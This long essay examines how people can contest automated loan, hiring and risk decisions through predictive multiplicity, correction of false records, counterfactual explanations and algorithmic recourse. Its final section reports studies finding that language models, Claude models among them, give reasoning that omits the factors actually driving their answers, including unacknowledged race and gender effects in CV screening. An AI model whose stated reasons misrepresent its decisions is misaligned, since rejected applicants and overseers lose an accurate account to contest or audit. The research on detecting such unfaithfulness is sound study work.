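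Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found much more disagreement in the records of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among more than 2 million small decision trees that performed comparably well, at least one contradicted the others for 52% of people. One contradicting tree in 2 million is weak evidence, so they prefer a measure they call the conflict ratio, which is the same quantity as the 0.37 above. The result also depends on how much accuracy a model may lose and still count as equally good. In two other experiments they allowed a loss of ten percentage points, whereas Singh and Castillo allowed about one. A bank could reasonably object that a model ten points less accurate than its own is not equally good.

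Training a few hundred models can be enough to estimate the ratio. In the COMPAS data, 500 retrained trees already exposed conflicts for 48% of people. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that varying the training data, for example by drawing random samples from it, matters more than training a very large number of models. They missed many of the conflicts when they trained every model on identical data.

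This takes little computation for a decision tree but a lot for a network of 330 million weights. The bank could keep its network frozen and refit only the small classifier on top, but then it would miss any disagreement that arises in the network itself. Such disagreement is likely. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how the random starting point alone can change individual predictions when engineers adapt a language model to a task. Larger models do not necessarily disagree more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that higher capacity reduced conflicts between predictions because it improved accuracy.

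Singh and Castillo also propose settling the disagreements in advance by giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. They describe this as a "built-in appeal", because the inmate receives what a successful objection would have won. The policy wrongly rated 28% of non-reoffenders as future reoffenders, compared with 43% for a single scoring model without the fairness search. But it missed 31% of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single model and 84% for the tool now in use.

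Under a similar policy the bank would lend to the applicant, since 37 models approve her. But Singh and Castillo defend their policy partly by arguing that doubt should favour a person who faces punishment. A refused loan is not a punishment, and the lender bears much of the cost if the most favourable of 100 models turns out to be wrong.

### When the record is false

Predictive multiplicity could miss the stranger's debt in the loan applicant's record. If all 100 models use the same false record, all 100 may refuse her. If they do, the conflict ratio will be zero even though the decision was wrong.

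She needs to see the record and to know what the model would have produced from the correct one. For the second, she needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*, the ability to submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the results. If she can prove that her true features are x rather than x̃, and the model decides differently for x, they conclude that the original decision was epistemically wrong. Her corrected score of 0.85 meets this condition.

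The argument assumes that the model decides correctly whenever its input is correct. No real model does so for everyone, so a bank could say that 0.85 may be an overestimate. But it would then have to explain why it trusted the same model when the score was 0.77. A corrected score is therefore unusually strong evidence, and for an applicant with proof it nearly settles the matter.

### When the model left something out

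Sometimes the record is accurate and the model is sound, but the data leave out something important. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she may have handwritten notes and a version history that show how she wrote it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such material *overruling evidence* if taking it into account changes which decision is epistemically correct. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their beliefs on everything they know.

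Huang and Grote describe a similar case as a *failure to generalise*, in which a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for one of them. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual reasoning does not apply to him. The counterfactual does not prove the prediction wrong, but it can help him see that his diagnosis is the evidence to bring, if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

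Freiesleben and colleagues support the principle with a theorem. They claim that if a lender knows the true probabilities, adding evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. This is true at a threshold τ of 0.5 but can fail at others. The proof assumes that comparing the true probability with τ gives the fewest errors, which holds in general only if τ is 0.5. They set τ to 0.5 for the counterexamples in the appendix, but the statement of the theorem does not include this condition.

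For example, a lender might approve only applicants whose probability of repayment is above 0.3. At first, every applicant has a probability of 0.28, so the lender refuses them all and is wrong about the 28% who would have repaid. New evidence then divides them into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.25. The lender now approves the first group and is wrong about the 69% who default. It refuses the second group and is wrong about the 25% who would have repaid. The overall error rate is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.47, up from 0.28.

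The lender is nevertheless better off. A threshold of 0.3 makes sense only if the costs of a wrong refusal and a wrong approval are in the ratio 7 to 3. If those costs are 0.7 and 0.3, the average cost was 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196 before the evidence arrived and is 0.5 × 0.69 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.191 afterwards. The theorem therefore holds at every threshold if it refers to the expected cost of errors rather than their number.

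At the bank's threshold of 0.80, a wrong approval counts four times as much as a wrong refusal. If every applicant had a 0.81 probability of repaying and new evidence split them into equal groups at 0.83 and 0.79, the bank would start refusing half of them, most of whom would have repaid. The bank should still consider the evidence, but it can't promise that fewer applicants will get a wrong decision as a result.

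In practice, the bank's model has no input for a letter from a future employer, so nobody can rerun the application with it. The applicant has to argue that the letter raises her probability of repayment enough, and a loan officer has to judge whether it does. The officer will also know that applicants submit good news and withhold bad news, whereas the theorem assumes that the lender sees the evidence about everyone, good or bad. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision makers should be most open to evidence the model has no input for when the model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person.

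### When the decision depends on something it should not

An accurate prediction can still be discriminatory. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination as a ground for contesting decisions, but Huang and Grote treat it as central. Counterfactual explanations are most useful for this kind of challenge. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has grounds to demand a new decision without showing that the model misjudged her abilities.

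Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that screened applicants using personality tests. His case led to a discrimination lawsuit. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have had to show that his illness explained the result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another candidate with the same score, who would also have got an interview with a better one, might have had no such reports.

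Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Behm might also have got an interview if he'd had more work experience, and a company that fears a lawsuit would rather tell him that. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this selection *explanation hacking* in *Explanation Hacking* (2024). The bank would be doing the same if it told the loan applicant only about her salary.

Their remedy is to give explanations meant to help people understand a decision rather than to advise them. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to contest the decision. A candidate rejected mainly for a low test score still has a complaint if being of a different race would also have changed the result. The company can't rule this out by checking each protected characteristic separately. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different,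 but accept her if both were. With ten such yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

### Letting the person choose the questions

Huang and Grote therefore want the decision subject to choose the counterfactuals. She would get a limited number of queries, because unrestricted queries could expose the model or other people's data. In each query, she would change some inputs and see the new result. Behm could have tested his personality score first and then his work experience. She could start with the explanation she finds most plausible, or spread her queries over different kinds of information.

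This resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, but they mostly assume that the bank and a creditworthy applicant want the same thing, and leave adversarial disputes to future work. Huang and Grote assume from the start that the company may prefer to hide its mistake. The same worry applies to predictive multiplicity, because a bank could pick 100 models that agree with its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues would require the bank to draw the models at random and without reference to the applicant's data.

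Queries help only a person who knows what to ask. The loan applicant may have thousands of transactions on file, and she could use up her queries on her rent and salary without testing the debt collection. If she reads the record first, one query is enough. For harder cases, Huang and Grote suggest case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who could have told Yaojun to ask about his diet or Behm to ask about his test. They admit this would be expensive and don't say how much expense would be acceptable.

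### Does European law already require this evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to most of this evidence. Article 22 lets a person express her point of view, which they read as a right to submit overruling evidence. They also see no reason to limit the right to an explanation to the usual techniques, so it could include what-if queries and a report on how far equally good models disagree. They cite the regulation's preamble, which asks companies to correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of errors low.

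The argument is strongest for the record, because other articles of the GDPR already provide for access and correction. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling gives it some support for what-if queries, although the Court did not let the customer choose which data to change. The claim to a report on predictive multiplicity is the most speculative, because it depends on a broad reading of "explanation" and on the non-binding preamble.

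Companies have objections, some of which Freiesleben and colleagues raise. A bank would have to train many models, each meeting the same standards of fairness and accountability. Query access might reveal trade secrets, and staff would have to read whatever applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest is close to meaningless without such evidence, and that a company that cannot afford to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. The cost objection is weaker for small models, since Frohnapfel and colleagues needed so few retrained versions. Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse the loan applicant's single query, which would reveal two scores and nothing about the weights.

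Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using the conflict ratio to meet the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems document accuracy for "specific persons". The act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for each group are enough. The documentation goes to authorities and to the organisations that use the system, so a bank might learn that its models were split 63 to 37 over an applicant, but these provisions would not oblige it to tell her.

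## Do counterfactual explanations and recourse give people a way to change the outcome?

Many people who are refused a loan have nothing to contest. Their records are accurate, their debts are too high, and they want to know how to get the loan next time. Algorithmic recourse turns a counterfactual explanation into advice on how to do that, on the assumption that the bank will apply the same rule when they reapply. That assumption is often wrong, and some people can't follow the advice.

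### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual into a calculation. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan. To find such a statement, an algorithm solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

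In this formula, x is the refused record, x′ is a changed version of it, f(x′) is the model's score for that version and y′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from the real record. Engineers adjust the record while holding the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training, and increase λ until the score is close enough to y′.

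The distance d adds up the changes in all features:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how far people typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people differ a lot in that feature. Using a sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

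The counterfactual a person receives depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an ordinary squared distance, one counterfactual changed a student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. Rescaling the features fixed this, but the counterfactuals for Black students still changed their race as well as their exam score. This is evidence that the network treated race as relevant, but students can't use these counterfactuals as advice because they can't change their race.

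Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore allow only changes that a person could make:

min cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes to the record, and A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with record x. A(x) can exclude changes to age, for instance, and allow a person to gain a doctorate but not lose one. The result is a list of options called a *flipset*. In one invented example, a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

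Their method can also prove that no action in A(x) would work. When Wachter and colleagues' method fails to find a solution, one might still exist that the algorithm missed. Such a proof matters to a regulator because an accurate model can still leave some people with no way to qualify. For example, if a bank's model requires applicants to meet all ten yes-or-no conditions, and one of them is a fact about the applicant's past, anyone who fails that condition will be rejected for as long as the bank uses the model.

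The guarantee covers linear models whose inputs are things people can act on. The bank that refused the woman with the stranger's debt also uses a linear classifier, but its inputs are the 1,024 coordinates of her embedding, which she can't act on directly. The search has to go back through the network to her record, and this makes it less dependable. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, about 200 combinations, with up to 50 refused cases in each. On data about credit defaults, Wachter and colleagues' method found a working change for everyone when the model was linear, but for only 70% when it was a neural network. The search took 0.8 seconds with the linear model and 38 seconds with the network. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the success rate of a method called LARR fell from 100% with the linear model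 to zero with the network. These networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which makes them far smaller than Nubank's.

### When one change causes another

Another applicant's bank might use a formula simple enough to work through by hand. Her score is 0.4 × income − 0.8 × debt, with both in units of €10,000, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0. She earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, so her score is 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. She needs another 0.4, which she can get by earning €10,000 more or owing €5,000 less.

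By Wachter and colleagues' distance measure, reducing her debt is a smaller change than raising her income, unless debts in the bank's data vary less than half as much as incomes. The measure doesn't capture which change would be easier for her. If she can't earn more, paying off all her debt would raise her score only to 1.2, so she would have no recourse at a bank with a threshold above that.

Both pieces of advice assume that she changes one number and the other stays put. But someone who earns more may also pay off debt faster. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed treating advice as an intervention in a system of causes and effects. As Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, state the problem, the aim is to find the cheapest feasible action A for which the model approves the resulting record

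x^CF = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

F is a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. F⁻¹ works backwards from the applicant's record to the personal circumstances that the equations do not explain. F_A then applies the equations forwards to the same circumstances, with the chosen feature fixed at its new value. The resulting record must also be plausible, meaning that it resembles real people's records.

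Suppose each extra €10,000 of income leads the applicant to cut her debt by €3,000, so that debt = u − 0.3 × income, where u stands for everything else that affects her debt. Her record gives 2 = u − 0.9, so u is 2.9. If her income rises by €6,250 to 3.625, her debt falls to 2.9 − 0.3 × 3.625 = 1.8125, and her score is 1.45 − 1.45 = 0. She therefore needs €6,250 more income rather than €10,000.

Advice that ignores causes can also understate how much a person needs to change. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. An extra 0.5 of income seems to be enough. But if she spends a share α of any extra income, she needs 0.5/(1 − α), which is twice as much when α is one half. If she spends all of it, no pay rise will get her the loan.

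The bank therefore has to know which features affect which, and its data may not show this. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom two accounts fit the data equally well. Either saving more reduces people's debt, or debt keeps them from saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each account fails under the other, while advice to change both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both.

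Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a lender is less cautious. In a simulated system with 20 features and 1,000 refused people, they first offered advice only if it worked under every plausible account of the causes. They found such advice for 341 people, and it actually worked for 251 of them. When they allowed advice that failed under some accounts, 436 people received it and it worked for only 184. The success rate among those advised fell from 74% to 42%. A lender that wants to look helpful might still prefer the second policy because it gives more people advice. But someone who spends a year following useless advice is worse off than if they had received none.

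Even if a recommendation is based on the right causes, the applicant's circumstances may change before she reapplies. Plečko and colleagues compare her to a student who fails an exam, follows the advice to attend office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability is probably the same, but she may have slept better or worse. A careful lender can at most recommend the least demanding action that succeeds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and tell the applicant that probability.

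### When the bank changes its rule

Advice also holds only as long as the rule behind it stays the same. For example, the bank might raise its threshold from 0 to 0.2 while the second applicant is working on her finances.

| What happens | New score | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She earns €10,000 more and her debt stays the same | 0 | Approved | Refused |
| She pays off €5,000 | 0 | Approved | Refused |
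| She earns €6,250 more and her debt falls by €1,875 | 0 | Approved | Refused |
| She earns €10,000 more and her debt falls by €3,000 | 0.24 | Approved | Approved |

In the first three rows, the applicant does exactly what was necessary and is refused again. In the fourth, she succeeds by luck, because the bank ignored the link between income and debt and asked for too much, and the extra effort gave her a margin. Under the new threshold, the correct advice would have been to increase her income by €9,375.

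Researchers have designed methods that build in such a margin. Ahmed and colleagues tested several by computing advice for models trained on one set of German credit records, then checking it against models trained on another set, which stood in for the future. For seven methods applied to a neural network, the share of advice that worked on both models ranged from 34% to 100%, with four of the seven between 68% and 76%. LARR reached 100% but had found no advice at all for the COMPAS network, so a bank could not assume that the best method in one test would work elsewhere.

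Making advice durable can also make it impossible to follow. On the credit-default data, ROAR, a method designed to withstand changes in the model, altered all 20 of the model's inputs on average. Those inputs include sex and age group, which the benchmark classes as unchangeable. CoGS, a method not designed to withstand model changes, altered 1.3 inputs on average and still worked for 98% of people on the neural network.

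Advice can fail even if the bank replaces its model with one that is equally accurate and no stricter, because equally accurate models can disagree about individual applicants (predictive multiplicity). Suppose the new model scores the second applicant at 0.2 × income − 0.5 × debt. Her score is still −0.4, but €10,000 more income now raises it only to −0.2. Paying off €8,000 of debt would satisfy both models, though that is €3,000 more than the first model required.

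*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) generalises this idea. Given a limit on how much a person can change, its algorithm looks for the action with the best worst-case result across competing models, which can be of different types, such as decision trees and neural networks. In tests on six datasets, allowing larger changes generally helped, but requiring approval from more diverse models could reduce success substantially. Sometimes no single action satisfies every model, however much effort the person makes.

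Wachter and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, in which the lender promises by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The lender, which controls the model, would then bear the risk that the model changes. It would still need to be careful about what it promised, because some people might meet the terms without becoming more likely to repay.

### When many people follow the advice

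Such a promise is harder to keep when places are limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four applicants for two places. The two lowest scorers learn that they needed a score of 0.51, and both improve enough to reach it. In the next round they compete with two newcomers, one of whom has a higher score, so one of the original two is rejected again despite reaching 0.51.

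In Ceccon and colleagues' larger simulation, applicants could give up, fail to make the recommended changes or wait before reapplying. Advice is usually based on the most recent threshold, and the system accepted only about 40% of applicants who had followed such advice in full. The researchers then trained a second system to predict how the field of applicants would develop and to set a higher target. This could raise the figure to about 95%, but fewer people reached the target. Guaranteeing that the advice would stay valid for five rounds instead of one made it even harder to follow.

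*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) examines the same problem with a lender that always accepts the top 40% of applicants. People who made the effort to reach the old threshold, as advised, had barely better chances than if they had done nothing. Even ideal advice could help at most two thirds of the refused, and only by displacing everyone the lender had first accepted. On Californian income data, allowing each person to make much larger changes raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.4%, but average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11 on the study's scale. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about the same success rate with an effort of 0.61. Much of the effort cancels out because applicants raise the threshold for each other as they improve.

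How far this applies to loans depends on the lender. Applicants don't compete with each other if a bank approves everyone above a fixed score, but they do if it has a fixed sum to lend, or if an employer has one vacancy. The numbers also come from simulated behaviour. Neither Ceccon and colleagues nor Jabbari followed real applicants who had acted on a lender's advice, so the 40% depends on assumptions about how many people reapply and how fast they improve.

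### When the score improves but the person's prospects do not

The advice can stop working if many people follow it at once, even if places are unlimited. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to screen applicants for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant who is advised to be more active could install a tool that posts trivial changes every day. If many do so, activity stops indicating skill, the next model the company trains will give it no weight, and the advice will no longer work. König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if it still works after the company has retrained its model on people who followed it.

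The flipset described earlier has the same weakness. Opening a savings account may raise a credit score because people with savings tend to repay, but opening an empty account doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. If thousands of applicants open empty accounts, the bank will learn to disregard them.

König and colleagues compare two conditions that advice might have to meet:

- causal recourse: P(L̂ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t
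- improvement-focused recourse: P(L = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t

L̂ is the model's decision, L is whether the person is really qualified, and do(a) means she takes action a. The first condition is that the action will probably change the decision. The second is that the action will probably make her qualified, and an accurate model will then usually approve her too.

König and colleagues tested causal recourse, improvement-focused recourse and ordinary counterfactuals on five kinds of simulated data and on real data about students' first-year college grades. They then retrained the model on a mixture in which a third of the data came from people who had followed the advice. For the college data, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% under ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, but did not change under improvement-focused recourse. The size of the gap is partly due to the study's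 design, which assumed that changing a symptom of ability always took less effort than changing a cause. Where real improvement is easier, all three methods might give the same advice.

Advice to change a genuine cause can also fail. In another example from König and colleagues, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the company accepts them. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, all of whom score low on an unrecorded trait, the ability to work independently. If these people get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, although on paper they now look like the other graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share among people with a degree and GitHub activity falls to about 43%, so the company's next model rejects everyone in that group, including graduates who never needed advice. Improvement-focused recourse with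 a high target would not have recommended the degree to people it was so unlikely to help. König and colleagues also prove that advice to change only causes is safe under certain conditions, such as when the unrecorded influences are drawn afresh before each application.

König and colleagues conclude that lenders and employers should recommend only changes that actually improve a person's qualifications. This is good advice for a bank too, because it could then afford to keep its contractual promise. But the bank would need to know what causes people to repay, and König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rarely available. The bank also never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid.

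### Who decides what a person can change?

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that such explanations depend on several hidden assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world. "Increase your income by €10,000" states a result, but the applicant still has to work out whether to ask for a raise, change jobs or take a second one. Another is that the spread of the training data shows how changes in different features compare. In the worked example, it made paying off €5,000 look easier than earning €10,000, without any information about the applicant's life. A third is that the features matter only for the decision, whereas a second job also affects her health and her family.

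They add that the advice assumes a stable model that gives yes-or-no answers and never gives a person a worse result for improving. The last condition can fail in practice. In Freiesleben and colleagues' example, a badly fitted model approved only people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.20 who was advised to reach 0.26 but improved to 0.80 would be refused again.

Budde and colleagues propose that applicants say in advance which features they cannot change, and rank or rate the others by difficulty. The algorithm then searches only among the actions open to that person. This makes the advice more realistic, but in their experiments strict personal limits substantially reduced how often it worked and how plausible the resulting records were. The limits also revealed differences between social groups in the effort required and the plausibility of the results, which were hidden when everyone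 had the same list of changeable features. To respect an applicant's choices, the bank would also have to learn more about her private circumstances, which not everyone will welcome.

Budde and colleagues quote an objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano, who suspect that the people who most often need recourse have the least time, money and energy to pursue it. Advice can then present a structural disadvantage as a personal failing. Jabbari's simulation of competition suggests how this might happen unintentionally. On one set of income data, the algorithm recommended action to 84% of eligible men but only 67% of eligible women, and the gain in acceptance was about 23% for men and 11% for women. The algorithm balanced total cost against total success, an objective that did not require equal treatment.

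Barocas and colleagues also object that the decision maker gains unchecked power by choosing which features to mention. An outside check on that choice would help less if the lender could design the model to produce the explanations it wanted. Slack and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that this is possible with several common methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, which offers people a range of options. The designer trains a neural network so that a slight change in a person's record leads to drastically different advice. A lender could use this to give favoured customers an easier route to approval.

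Slack and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on neural networks and assumed that the designer knows which method the auditor will use. They suggest using methods that give similar advice for similar records, which would remove the weakness the attack exploits. An auditor could also keep the choice of method secret, but it is an open question whether an attack designed for one method would work against another.

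### Advice for someone who was wrongly refused

All these formulas assume the record x is correct. If the woman with the stranger's debt on her file made the recommended changes, she alone would have to make up for the bank's mistake, and the false entry might remain.

Wachter and colleagues can reply that they never intended counterfactuals only as advice. A person whose file contains tens of thousands of items cannot check them all, but a counterfactual shows her which ones affected the result. This use is also one of their reasons for ignoring how a change in one item might cause changes in others. Earning more might reduce her debts, but deleting a false debt from her file does not change her income. Changing one item and leaving the rest alone is therefore the right way to find the effect of an error, even though it gives poor advice about the future.

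A flipset could help in the same way, since it lists each feature's current value beside the required one. An applicant who reads that the bank recorded her debt as $3,250 may notice that the figure is wrong. But the smallest change may involve her income instead, and then she would not see the debt figure.

Ustun and colleagues' restriction to feasible actions can also hide errors in an applicant's file. Suppose the file contained a stranger's bankruptcy. Because no one can undo a past bankruptcy, the algorithm would exclude it from the set of feasible actions, A(x), and advise her to earn more, although the bankruptcy is the entry she most needs to see. To serve both applicants with accurate files and those whose files contain errors, a lender has to run two searches, one over the things a person can change and one over every entry that might be false.

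It also has to word the results differently. The same calculation can produce "Reduce your debts by $3,000" and "our file shows a $3,000 debt collection, without which we would have approved you", but only the second gives her a reason to check the file.

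## Can the reasons for a decision be recovered when a model reads text, images or long histories?

Recourse methods look for the smallest change to named quantities, such as income and debt, that would flip a decision. A CV, a photograph or 24 months of transactions can't be broken down into a short list of such quantities, and the smallest change that flips the decision may be impossible for a person to make or unrelated to merit. Language models can give reasons for their answers in fluent prose, but those may not be the reasons that drove the decision, so someone has to test whether they are.

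### When the nearest counterfactual means nothing

The loan applicant's embedding shows the problem in its simplest form. Her sum is 1.2, and the bank's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a sum of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, so she needs another 0.186. The smallest change to her embedding z that achieves this, measured in a straight line, is

z′ = z + 0.186 w/‖w‖²

where w again stands for the classifier's weights. Each coordinate moves slightly, in proportion to its weight. The formula always has an answer, but there may be no transaction history that the network would turn into z′, so the bank can't translate it into anything she could check.

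Searching over the input itself avoids this problem but can turn up *adversarial examples*, inputs that resemble real data but that the model misclassifies. Freiesleben explains in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) that the same calculation finds both. In one example, an applicant gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she has. In another, random dots around a handwritten 0 make a program read it as a 5.

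Such errors are common with images because an image contains so many numbers. Even a small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784, and the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Training images of different classes also lie far apart. An image that is very close to an image of a 0 but gets a different label is therefore probably in a region that contains no training images, where the model's answers are unreliable. These errors are less common with tables that have a few named columns.

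Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and argue that they differ in whether people can interpret the change to the input. Freiesleben objects that a perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, since an adversarial example requires a wrong answer. The classifier gives that wrong answer for the altered input, so it is not evidence against the original decision.

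For a CV, the closest change is often to the wording or layout. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's CV in five ways, including bullet points, continuous prose and text jumbled as if by faulty document conversion. An automatic check confirmed that the facts stayed the same. Six small open language models then scored each CV separately. The best, a version of Llama 3.1, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but changing the presentation altered 30% of its comparisons between candidates. For the other models, 29% to 46% of comparisons changed. These rates of change somewhat overstate the problem, because about a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, and a change from a tie to a preference also counted.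 The models were also much smaller than the best commercial ones.

A rejected candidate might learn that she would have got an interview if she had listed the same experience in bullet points. This counterfactual would be true, but she would learn nothing from it about her qualifications. It would be a reason to ask for a review, but it would not prove that the refusal was wrong.

In long histories, the order of events also matters. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) gives the example of Bob, whose loan application passes through events such as an email about missing information and his reply. A sensible counterfactual can't have him answer the email before the bank sends it. Deleting entries is easier, and a bank could find the stranger's $3,000 debt by removing each entry in turn and rerunning the model, which takes 2,000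 reruns for 2,000 entries. But if the debt also led to a late fee, the bank might have to remove both entries to change the decision, and there are 1,999,000 possible pairs.

### Searching only among realistic inputs

Engineers can limit the search to realistic images by adding a generative model, which has learned to produce examples like those in its training data. The algorithm then changes the numerical code from which the generative model produces an image, instead of individual pixels, and the classifier scores the result.

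In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) compared three methods for changing an image of a handwritten 9 so that a classifier would read it as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A second method returned what looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, used a generative model and returned an image that looked much more like a 7. The classifier was highly confident that all three images were 7s.

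REVISE's image is convincing because the generative model has learned what a 7 looks like, but the classifier may not have. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two requirements for a counterfactual x′:

- plausible: x′ ~ p(x | y⁺)
- faithful: x′ ~ p_θ(x | y⁺)

Here y⁺ is the desired class and θ the classifier's weights. A plausible counterfactual resembles real members of the class, and a faithful one resembles what the classifier has learned about the class. The paper's method, ECCCo, uses no separate generative model, so its images look realistic only to the extent that the classifier has learned what real members of the class look like. If an image looks like noise, that is useful information about the classifier, which a more realistic image would have hidden.

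Realistic images can also mislead, because a classifier may react to odd details in them. To address this, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, train a smoother copy of the classifier, use it to search for counterfactuals, and confirm each result on the original. They also produce several different counterfactuals for each image. One classifier stopped labelling a person as blond both when the method darkened the hair and when it added a beard. The beard result is more useful because a beard has nothing to do with hair colour.

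Text is harder to alter gradually. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that minor edits can drastically change a text's meaning, as when someone deletes "not" from "did not finish the degree". Researchers commonly score text counterfactuals by how often they flip the result, how close they stay to the original meaning and how fluent they are, as in *iFlip* (2026). A rewritten CV could score well on all three and still mislead the employer about which change mattered. For example, a language model that adds a master's degree might also upgrade the job titles, because the two tend to go together.

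### Does a language model's account match its behaviour?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and an employer could copy it into a rejection letter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such accounts are unlikely to reflect real introspection, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. An explanation can have both faults. In one medical question from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on a Claude model's answers. The model's explanations often omitted both, but always cited several details that had little effect, such as the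 findings of the physical examination.

One common test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints, and that models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

Two studies test decisions more like the ones people contest. In the first, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of real CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, along with realistic details about the employer. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the signal reversed the decision for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these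 cases.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such omissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might matter. The system then writes two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and counts the pairs in which only one version succeeds. It reports the factor if one version succeeds significantly more often in these pairs and the tested model's reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of them. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

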